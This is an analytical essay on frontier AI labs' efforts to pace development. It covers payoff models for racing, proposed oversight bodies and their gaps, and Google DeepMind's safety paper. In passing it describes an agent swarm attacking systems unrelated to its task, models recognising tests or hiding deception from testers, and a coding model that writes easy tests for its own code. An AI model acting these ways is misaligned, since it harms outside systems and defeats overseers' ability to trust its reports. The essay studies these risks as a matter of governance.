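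He made a milder version of the point in a joint session with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get AGI right, but that this would need coordination. He thought technical safety was very tractable if the best minds had time to work on it together, and much harder if separate projects raced. Earlier in the session he had said with some pride that Google was getting used to putting its models into products ever faster.

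Amodei, who expected powerful AI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be "between me and Demis", and said he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

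### When slowing down pays

Whether the two could agree to slow down depends on what each would gain by racing while the other slowed. Suppose two labs must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are made up and show how good each outcome is for your lab.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your lab slows** | 4 | 0 |
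| **Your lab races** | 3 | 2 |

If both labs slow down, AGI is safer and neither falls behind. A lab that races alone gains customers but builds AGI less safely than it would like, so its payoff is 3. A lab that slows down alone has a payoff of 0, because it loses its position and its rival rushes ahead anyway.

Let p be the chance that the other lab slows. Slowing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better only if p is above 2/3. At even odds, slowing is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. Two labs that both prefer a joint slowdown to any other outcome could therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will slow.

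More rivals make a conditional slowdown harder. If a lab has four rivals that decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, the chance that all four slow must be above 2/3. Each must therefore be about 90% likely to slow, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. With ten rivals, the figure is 96%. Hassabis's condition, which includes every country, would be very hard to meet if each had to guess what the others would do.

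A conditional promise helps because labs no longer have to guess what the others will do. If every lab starts slowing on the same day and can see that the others have too, no lab has to risk the payoff of 0, and the choice is between 4 for everyone and 2 for everyone.

The payoff for racing alone might be 5 instead of 3 for a lab that expected racing to give it a decisive lead and trusted itself to use that lead well. Racing would then be worth 5 if the other lab slows and 2 if it races, while slowing would be worth 4 and 0. Racing is better in both cases, so the lab would do better to race however confident it was that the other would slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the game with a payoff of 3 for racing alone is an assurance game, or stag hunt.

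Hassabis has called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, as did Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But his answer to Chang fits the assurance game better. In a prisoner's dilemma, Google would do best by carrying on while everyone else paused, so a chief executive who followed Google's interests would not want to join the pause. Perhaps each description fits a different decision. A lab that skips three months of testing on a finished product gains customers and probably won't cause a catastrophe, whereas racing alone to AGI could be disastrous even for the winner.

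In one answer, Amodei described his contest with Hassabis as something that two people who wanted the same outcome could settle, and the contest with China as one where the other side would cheat. His claim about China is less certain than he made it sound, since Chinese leaders also have reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls. But if he is right, a promise from Google and Anthropic to slow down if everyone else does would have little effect, because its condition would never be met.

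### Why promises need checking

A public promise alone gives a rival lab little reason to change its mind, even in the assurance game, where a promise seems most useful because the labs lack only confidence in each other. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out the problem in 1990. A lab that secretly means to race gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races, so it too wants its rival to believe it will slow down, and it would make the same promise as an honest lab.

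A promise is more convincing if making it would harm a dishonest lab. For example, a lab could let outsiders watch its training runs, which would ruin a lab that was cheating but only annoy an honest one.

Checking matters even more if racing alone is worth 5. Suppose the labs have agreed to slow down and one cheats. It gets 2 if the others catch it at once and go back to racing, and 5 if they don't. If the chance of being caught is c, cheating is worth 5 − 3c on average, which is less than the 4 for honesty when c is above 1/3. Inspectors could therefore miss nearly two-thirds of cheating, and it would still be worth less than honesty. This assumes that the others can catch up once they find out. If a few months of secret work were enough to reach AGI, the cheat would keep most of its gain, and inspectors would have to be much quicker and more reliable.

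In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 staff at the leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

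Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI went further, saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards.

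### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", Amodei published a plan for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

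His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI could advance unchecked, with government help where competition law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the second and third depended on others.

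*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that other AI leaders responded to the essay the same day. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis posted at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that, although the details needed work, "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

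Berkowitz said this meant the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. That is fair for the three labs whose chief executives had spoken. But Hassabis was by then Google DeepMind's chair, and neither Pichai nor Kavukcuoglu, who could have slowed Gemini down, had joined him in the endorsement that day.

Altman soon called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

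The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump was less enthusiastic and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. His administration's main worry was losing the American lead over China. David Sacks, who had left the administration, made the same argument, then dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was a bid for rules that favoured them or "an election-season psyop".

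Sacks was asking for a unilateral slowdown, while the labs had offered only a joint one. A lab could refuse his request and still sincerely want a joint slowdown. But his suspicion is reasonable, because a company that likes racing can safely support a slowdown if it expects nobody to meet the conditions.

### Google's commitments by December

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies, including Google, agreed to a voluntary accord on what the White House called super intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Pichai signed for Google, committing it to internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by its board (IANS, 2026, *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super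 Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

These commitments concern how carefully Google checks its models, and Google could keep them all without slowing down. They might still help with a later slowdown, because independent auditors could confirm that a lab has slowed. Google doesn't appear to have publicly promised to slow down, either alone or if others do. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviewed the subject on 2 December, has a section on Anthropic's voluntary steps and another on OpenAI's wish to pace development, but none on Google. This is weak evidence that Google has made no such promise.

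Google's releases don't show whether it has slowed down. It released three Gemini 4 models that autumn, but Anthropic and OpenAI also released new flagships. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a lab can say it is pacing and still release a model every month. Outsiders can't judge Google's pace without an agreed normal speed to compare it with.

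Amodei (2026) tried to be more definite that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require companies to assess risks, test and audit their models, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people) and to control the pace of frontier development generally. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. His plan is therefore more modest than the pause Hassabis said in January he could support, and probably easier to agree on.

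Google's position in the race complicates Hassabis's endorsement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. If a speed limit let every lab improve at the same rate, Anthropic would stay ahead of Google. If there were instead a ceiling that no lab could exceed until it passed certain tests, Google could catch up while the leaders waited. In January, when Google had the lead, the speed limit would have suited it better. Hassabis didn't say which he preferred, and this may be one of the details he thought needed working through.

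### What slowing alone could achieve

Hassabis goes too far in claiming that one company, or even the West, would achieve nothing by slowing down alone, but how wrong he is depends on who slows down. Suppose the leading lab is twelve months from AGI and the second is fifteen. If the leader stops, the second lab builds AGI three months later than the leader would have. Those three months could be valuable if researchers used them well, but if the second lab were much more careless than the leader, stopping might leave the world worse off.

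A pause by the second lab would not delay AGI in this example, since the leader would still get there in twelve months. Google was in roughly that position for most of 2026, so on timing alone Hassabis was nearly right about a pause at Google. He was less right in January, just after Gemini 3 took the lead, when Google could have paused for a few months without any rival getting much further than Google already had.

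The West as a whole could slow down for longer than a single lab could. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down by as much as their lead over China, and that going further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. It isn't clear that the lead is that long. In a paper on competition with China in 2028, Anthropic described a substantial American lead in computing power but said that Chinese labs were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. If the lead were eight months, American labs could safely slow down by at most eight months, which is well short of two years but still substantial.

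They might be able to give up more than that, because Chinese labs learn from American ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China down. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on a better model's answers. If American labs slowed by twelve months and this slowed Chinese labs by four, the lead would shrink by only eight. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the effect would fade as Chinese labs relied more on their own research.

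A lab can also slow down to set an example. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the release of the first Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Claude came out in March 2023, so the delay covered the previous autumn, when OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of the false rumour about Anthropic. Anthropic's delay didn't slow OpenAI down, apparently because OpenAI didn't know about it. A public promise not to release anything before the spring might have worked better.

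The embedded evaluators are a more encouraging case. Anthropic committed to them without asking anyone else to go first, and within days Altman said OpenAI would follow. In his November essay, Amodei explained how this kind of influence can work. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than reaching AGI six months late, and rivals are less likely to copy an example that requires a large sacrifice. Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company sets the strongest example but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

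Google could have promised to slow down by a stated amount if Anthropic and OpenAI did the same, without waiting for the whole world to agree, and invited the same evaluators in to check. That would have left China out, so the three companies could have slowed only as much as their lead over China allowed. The promise would have been useful even from a company in third place, because the leaders could not safely slow down while Google was free to overtake them.

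## The 2026 proposal for a US-led standards body

Hassabis's most detailed plan for coordinating the labs needs only one government to act. He published it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stopped being Google DeepMind's chief executive. He wants the United States to set up what he calls the Standards Body to test the most capable AI models before release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

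Part of the plan already existed, because in early June Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary federal review of advanced models' national security risks before release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). Later that month the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no agreed procedure. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". In his essay, he proposed adding a permanent body of experts, a route from voluntary testing to a legal requirement, and the possibility of a coordinated slowdown.

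### From a benchmark score to the US market

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold. A model that scored above the threshold would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". These labels would apply to models from any country, whether or not they were open (available for anyone to download). Models below the threshold, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

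Hassabis wants the body to update the benchmarks regularly as AI improves. If the threshold for testing rises with the best models, a model that needs testing in 2026 might be exempt in 2027, although it would be just as good at finding weaknesses in a hospital's software. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous capabilities could be in open models, beyond any government's control. Open models usually lag behind the best models, so a rising threshold might exempt them just as they became dangerous. A fixed threshold for each danger would prevent this, but the body would then have more models to test every year.

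At first, labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab that shared a model two days before launch would technically comply. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers would also check whether AI agents tried to get around their safeguards or showed signs of deception, and whether people could read the models' reasoning.

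The labs would help write the early tests, but a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. Hassabis therefore wants the body to develop its own secret tests and replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter. But a model that could recognise a test might behave well even on questions it had never seen. Readable reasoning would help, since testers could check it for signs that the model had recognised the test.

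Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the US market. Hassabis thinks this could happen quickly, but he doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough or what would count as a pass. Until then, the body would only encourage labs to follow good practices, such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details of their models. If the situation became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

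Most of the money would come from industry. In the essay, the board "includes" independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis went further with Axios, saying that independent members would be the majority and would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The proposal is surprising because he had turned against independent boards after the talks with Google. Perhaps he thinks trust can work between colleagues but not between rival companies. He would still need to explain why these independent directors would do better than the ones he had warned about.

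### FINRA and the SEC

Hassabis models the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Expulsion is serious because the law generally requires a firm to join FINRA before it can sell securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA by approving most of its rules, hearing appeals against its penalties and inspecting its work. The SEC can therefore step in if FINRA is too lenient with its members.

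Industry funding and a board with a public majority would be fairly easy to copy, but Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy worry about the industry funding in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare the plan to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They want the work of defining "safe" to be funded entirely from outside the industry, but would let the labs pay for shared testing equipment.

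The small number of labs makes the problem worse. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing almost any one of them would do it little harm. In April, Hassabis counted five or six other leading companies, not including the Chinese labs, Fortune reported. If seven companies split the cost equally and one left during the voluntary stage, the body would lose a seventh of its budget and some of the models that most needed testing.

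Testing AI models before release has little in common with FINRA's work, which is mainly checking how firms treat their customers. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every lab's models would soon produce such information, and foreign spies would want it. If the body kept too many of its findings secret, the public couldn't judge its work, but publishing them could show attackers what a model can do.

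Hassabis wants federal oversight but doesn't name the agency. Peter Wildeford thought the plan was better than nothing but not a substitute for full government action. He considered FINRA a poor model, with a heightened risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. According to Axios, Amodei preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models itself. Such an agency would depend less on the labs' money, but it would have to compete with them for experts while paying government salaries.

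Federal oversight could also make an agreed slowdown legal. Competitors who agree to limit output may break antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. Similar supervision might protect AI labs that agreed to slow down, but Congress would probably have to provide for it.

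### One country instead of many

The standards body is much less ambitious than the CERN for AGI that Hassabis described at Davos in January, and less international than the IAEA-style inspectorate he mentioned in 2023.

| | CERN-style project | IAEA-style body | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who builds AGI** | Scientists from the member countries, together | Companies and governments, separately | Competing companies |
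| **Who inspects** | The project checks its own work; others must inspect outside labs | International inspectors | The body's experts, with US agencies and laboratories |
| **Who can stop work** | The members, for work inside the project | Governments, after inspectors report a violation | Nobody at first; later the body could block a US release and perhaps coordinate a slowdown |
| **Which countries take part** | Those that join; it needs both the United States and China | Those that accept inspections | The United States, with foreign models covered if they enter its market |

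Hassabis still wanted top scientists to examine each advance rigorously, and still hoped to slow down near the end of AGI development. But he dropped joint building, so Google would keep Gemini and continue competing, and other countries would have no vote. This meant the plan could start without a treaty. It would also begin with inspectors, whom he had put last in 2023, when research came first.

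Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) notes that Hassabis's proposal followed "Plan A", a blueprint by influential researchers who want countries to coordinate a delay in building superintelligence. Hassabis hopes that other countries will agree on shared standards once an American body exists. Starting with an American body may be the only practical approach when AGI could be a few years away. But the first country to write the tests also decides what they measure, and other countries may not want to adopt rules they had no part in writing.

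### A model used only inside the lab

A lab might finish a model in January, use it to build a second, use the second to build a third, and release only the third, in December. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would see the third model in November at the earliest. By then the lab would have used the first two for most of a year to write its code and help train their successors. If the first model had learned to hide its mistakes, the third might have learned to do the same.

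Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked whether a company would escape oversight if it used a frontier model only to develop more powerful AI. Under the plan as Hassabis describes it, the company mostly would. The model could still make its developer a Frontier Lab, because the benchmarks measure capability, not sales, and the body would then encourage the lab to protect the model from theft. But the review takes place before a release, and the later requirement covers deployment in the US market, so neither would apply to a model used only inside the company.

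Aaron Scher, who researches AI governance, made the same criticism and added that much of the risk comes from internal use. The gap is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's essay, where he says people will need robust safeguards to control "recursively self-improving systems". A strict test could make the problem worse by giving labs a reason to keep their best models internal for longer. They would lose sales, but a lab that expected a decisive lead might accept that.

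If the body required a review before a lab first used a powerful model internally, it would need a way to find out that the model existed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, labs now decide for each release what outsiders may examine, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. A rival US plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does with large banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would also set hazard levels and the safeguards for each level. An examiner who found the hidden mistakes in January could object before the model was used to build anything else.

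The same gap would make a slowdown hard to enforce. A lab could appear to comply by not releasing models while it kept training in secret. Scher doubted that the body could start, verify or enforce a slowdown. In the earlier example of two labs, inspectors had to catch more than a third of cheating to make honesty the better choice. If they saw only finished models shortly before release, they would catch almost no cheating.

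### Whether testing is enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do after finding that a model was dangerous. The criticism is slightly unfair, since a model that failed the mandatory test couldn't enter the US market. But Hassabis doesn't say whether the lab could keep using the model internally or what would count as fixing it. If a model deceived its testers, the lab could train it until the tests found no more deception, and the model might then be honest or just better at hiding its deception.

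Soares also objected to Hassabis's phrase "even the experts disagree". He said that the experts disagreed over whether the chance of total catastrophe was about 5% or at least 50%, and that a reader of the essay wouldn't guess this. Scher thought that Hassabis's own claims, including that AGI was a few years away, warranted an international treaty to halt the creation of superintelligence. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence and opposed giving the industry regulatory power.

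The choice between testing and a ban depends largely on whether testers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If they can, a ban would give up new medicines and energy sources to prevent risks that a test could have caught. If they can't, a pass could persuade people to trust a dangerous model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate is of limited use when the system changes afterwards. Hassabis admits that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems given enough time, but a review of 30 days or less gives them very little.

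Supporters can reply that a ban would also need skilled testers and access to the labs, because a government that prohibited models above a certain level of capability would have to measure that level. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed Hassabis's framework and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The body would also have been useful in June, when the government and Anthropic had to invent a procedure while the company's models were frozen.

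Business analysts were divided too. 葉 (2026), in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術*, reports that a Gartner analyst thought self-regulation couldn't work because companies must put their shareholders first. The chief information officer of Acceligence was more hopeful because the labs share a risk of catastrophe. He suggested the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a better model than FINRA. The nuclear industry founded the institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and its members review one another's plants.

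The nuclear comparison helps Hassabis's case in one way. A dishonest broker mostly harms its own clients, but a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so every operator has a reason to care how the worst plant is run. AI labs have a similar reason. But American electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another, whereas a lab that explained how it had fixed a dangerous model might help a competitor overtake it. The nuclear industry also had a federal regulator with the power to shut down a plant.

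### China

A mandatory test would affect Chinese labs only if they wanted to sell in the United States. They could still build AGI and use it in China. If they released an open model, the US government could stop American cloud companies from offering it, but stopping people from downloading it would be much harder. 葉 quotes an independent security consultant who thought that an American standard without global support would probably fail and put American companies at a disadvantage. The review alone would set American companies back by at most 30 days per model, but American labs could lose their lead in a slowdown that left out China.

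Mallaby describes the wider problem as a trilemma in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and these goals partly conflict. Because voluntary testing takes so little time, it avoids most of the conflict but also does little to slow the race.

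According to The Wire China, Mallaby argued in a New York Times article after visiting China that American controls on chip exports had failed and that the United States and China should make an agreement on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. The comparison has limits, because satellites let each side count the other's missile silos but can't show what an AI model can do.

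An American standards body might still make an agreement easier. The US government would know more about its own labs, and it would have tests to offer China in exchange for Chinese ones. China would also have a system to build on, since it already issues licences under its own rules, as an analyst at Greyhound Research noted in remarks 葉 compiled from foreign press reports. But the analyst expected other countries to be wary of a US-led body focused on national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, even American allies such as Britain and Japan would be reluctant. China would therefore be unlikely to accept the body's results without its own inspectors.

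### What became of the plan

The White House seemed interested at first. Three days after the essay came out, Bloomberg reported that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), which summarises that report, says the proposal was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and technology companies that found the government's approach inconsistent. The administration then drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

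Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The three companies were already talking when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed three days later that the three were working on an idea from Hassabis's proposal.

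By 24 September they were planning to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises.

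The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources. The group had reportedly considered the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, among others, for leadership posts, and Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, as a possible scientific adviser. It hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

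Other AI companies had reason to worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, had already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The planners didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, although SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out at first might save smaller developers some money, but it would also let their largest competitors write standards that the smaller developers might later have to meet.

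The plan also lost the legal backing that gives FINRA its force. No law would require a lab to join SAFA, and no federal agency could correct it if it favoured its founders. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Members could agree on how to report an accident, but without a federal supervisor, an agreement to slow down would carry more antitrust risk. Hassabis had hoped for a working body by the end of 2026, but SAFA doesn't appear to have opened by early December.

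## The 2025 technical safety paper and what it assumes about other developers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) is Google DeepMind's fullest account of its own precautions, at more than a hundred pages. Its thirty authors include Legg, Dafoe and Turner, but not Hassabis. Turner resigned the following year over the Pentagon agreement.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" plans for a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is far more capable than Legg's minimal AGI. It aims to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". With most technologies, companies can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear. That doesn't work for harm that must not happen even once, so developers have to prepare with little evidence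 and will waste some of the effort. As a compromise, the paper covers dangers that could come from foreseeable improvements and leaves superintelligence for later.

### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by what drives the harm, because that largely determines the remedy. In misuse, a person is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets a model to help attack a power network. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and does something it knows its developer wouldn't want, such as giving a wrong answer that it has made convincing enough to survive checking. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing just one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls wouldn't have prevented the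 harm.

The paper deals with misuse and misalignment. It leaves out AI mistakes because the authors think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, makes severe harm from them much less likely. They see military use as a possible exception, since competition could push armies to deploy AI despite the risks.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves out structural risks for a different reason. Each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create by itself, and people may disagree politically about what would count as a solution. The paper's examples include people gradually handing political and economic decisions to AI, and dictatorships that AI makes permanent. A race between labs fits the paper's definition well, because no lab can end it just by being careful, but it isn't among the examples and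 is discussed separately as a governance problem.

### Five assumptions and a rival in front

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" bases its plan on five assumptions about how AI will develop. It doesn't discuss what each would mean if another lab were ahead, as OpenAI and Anthropic were for most of 2026.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes that the current paradigm will continue, with AI improving through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the paper cites a study that found a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. A rival that got ahead this way would have models much like Google's, so Google's safety methods would probably work on them too. It would be much worse if the rival got ahead with a new kind of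 AI. In that case, the authors write, they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach, and they would be starting over when someone else already had the system.

The paper also assumes that there is no human ceiling, meaning that AI could keep improving after it matches the best people. In 2024 the top chess program had a rating of 3643, against 2882 for the best human ever, so it would be expected to win about 98.8% of the points against him. People can't supervise systems like that unaided, so AI will have to help, and eventually do most of the safety research. A trailing lab would have weaker AI assistants for this work than the leader, but it would also have a weaker model to supervise. Its weaker assistants would be a serious problem only if it had to check the leader's model, for instance for a shared standards body.

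Shah and colleagues are very uncertain about timelines but think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of precautions that a company can add to its present methods at short notice. This suits a race, since Google wouldn't have to stop for years if a rival were close to AGI, but precautions that are ready in time may still not be good enough. The plan leaves out slower research, including formal methods, which try to prove mathematically how a system will behave, though Shah and colleagues think such research is worth funding. This research would gain most from the extra decade or two that Hassabis says he would have liked.

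Their assumption about acceleration, that automated AI research could plausibly feed on itself, matters most for a race. They use a simple growth model, in which A is the efficiency of a lab's AI software and I is its research effort:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A. On the right, β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, then research effort is cA, because better software gets more work out of the same machines. The growth rate becomes θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β), which keeps rising if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. For computer chess, the paper cites an estimate of 0.83 for λ/β, with a standard error of 0.15. Middle estimates for several other fields are above 1, but the data are too limited to rule out lower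 values. The model also overestimates growth by ignoring the need for experiments, and underestimates it by ignoring the growing supply of computers.

Suppose two labs follow this equation with equally powerful computers, and one stays six months behind the other. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as efficient. A short head start could therefore become decisive even if the time gap stayed the same. If growth slowed instead, the leader's advantage would shrink.

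Finally, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes approximate continuity: if computing power, data and research effort increase gradually, AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly. In one cited study, researchers predicted a model's average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Approximate continuity would let Google test its precautions on today's models and prepare for only the next few steps. A leading rival's releases would also give Google some warning of what was coming.

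That warning could fail, however. The assumption is that capabilities grow gradually relative to inputs, not time, so a rival with automated researchers could pass through several stages between one release and the next, and Google wouldn't know how much effort it was putting in. The paper also relies on the public to discover abilities that a developer has missed, which can't happen if a rival keeps its best models to itself.

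Shah expects more time than this might suggest. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025, he estimated that a full intelligence explosion would come years, not months, after the first automated AI researchers, because the first ones would be expensive and inefficient. He thought most AI was still a tool that made human researchers more productive. Amodei's warning nine months later about faster progress doesn't contradict this, since a good enough tool can speed up research a great deal without replacing researchers.

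### One model and its safeguards

Extending one of the paper's examples shows how the precautions fit together. In the extended example, Google trains a coding model and rewards it whenever engineers adopt one of its changes. The model becomes very good at finding software flaws that criminals would like to exploit. Google wanted it to learn to write good code, but it also learned to get its changes accepted, so it writes tests that its own code can easily pass.

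To deal with misuse, Google first measures what the model can do. Testers can't stage a real attack on a power network, so they set tasks that require similar skills. They also give the model tools and extra training, as a determined criminal might. In one case, researchers used such techniques to improve performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. If the model still does badly, Google can argue that it is too weak to cause severe harm and skip the expensive precautions.

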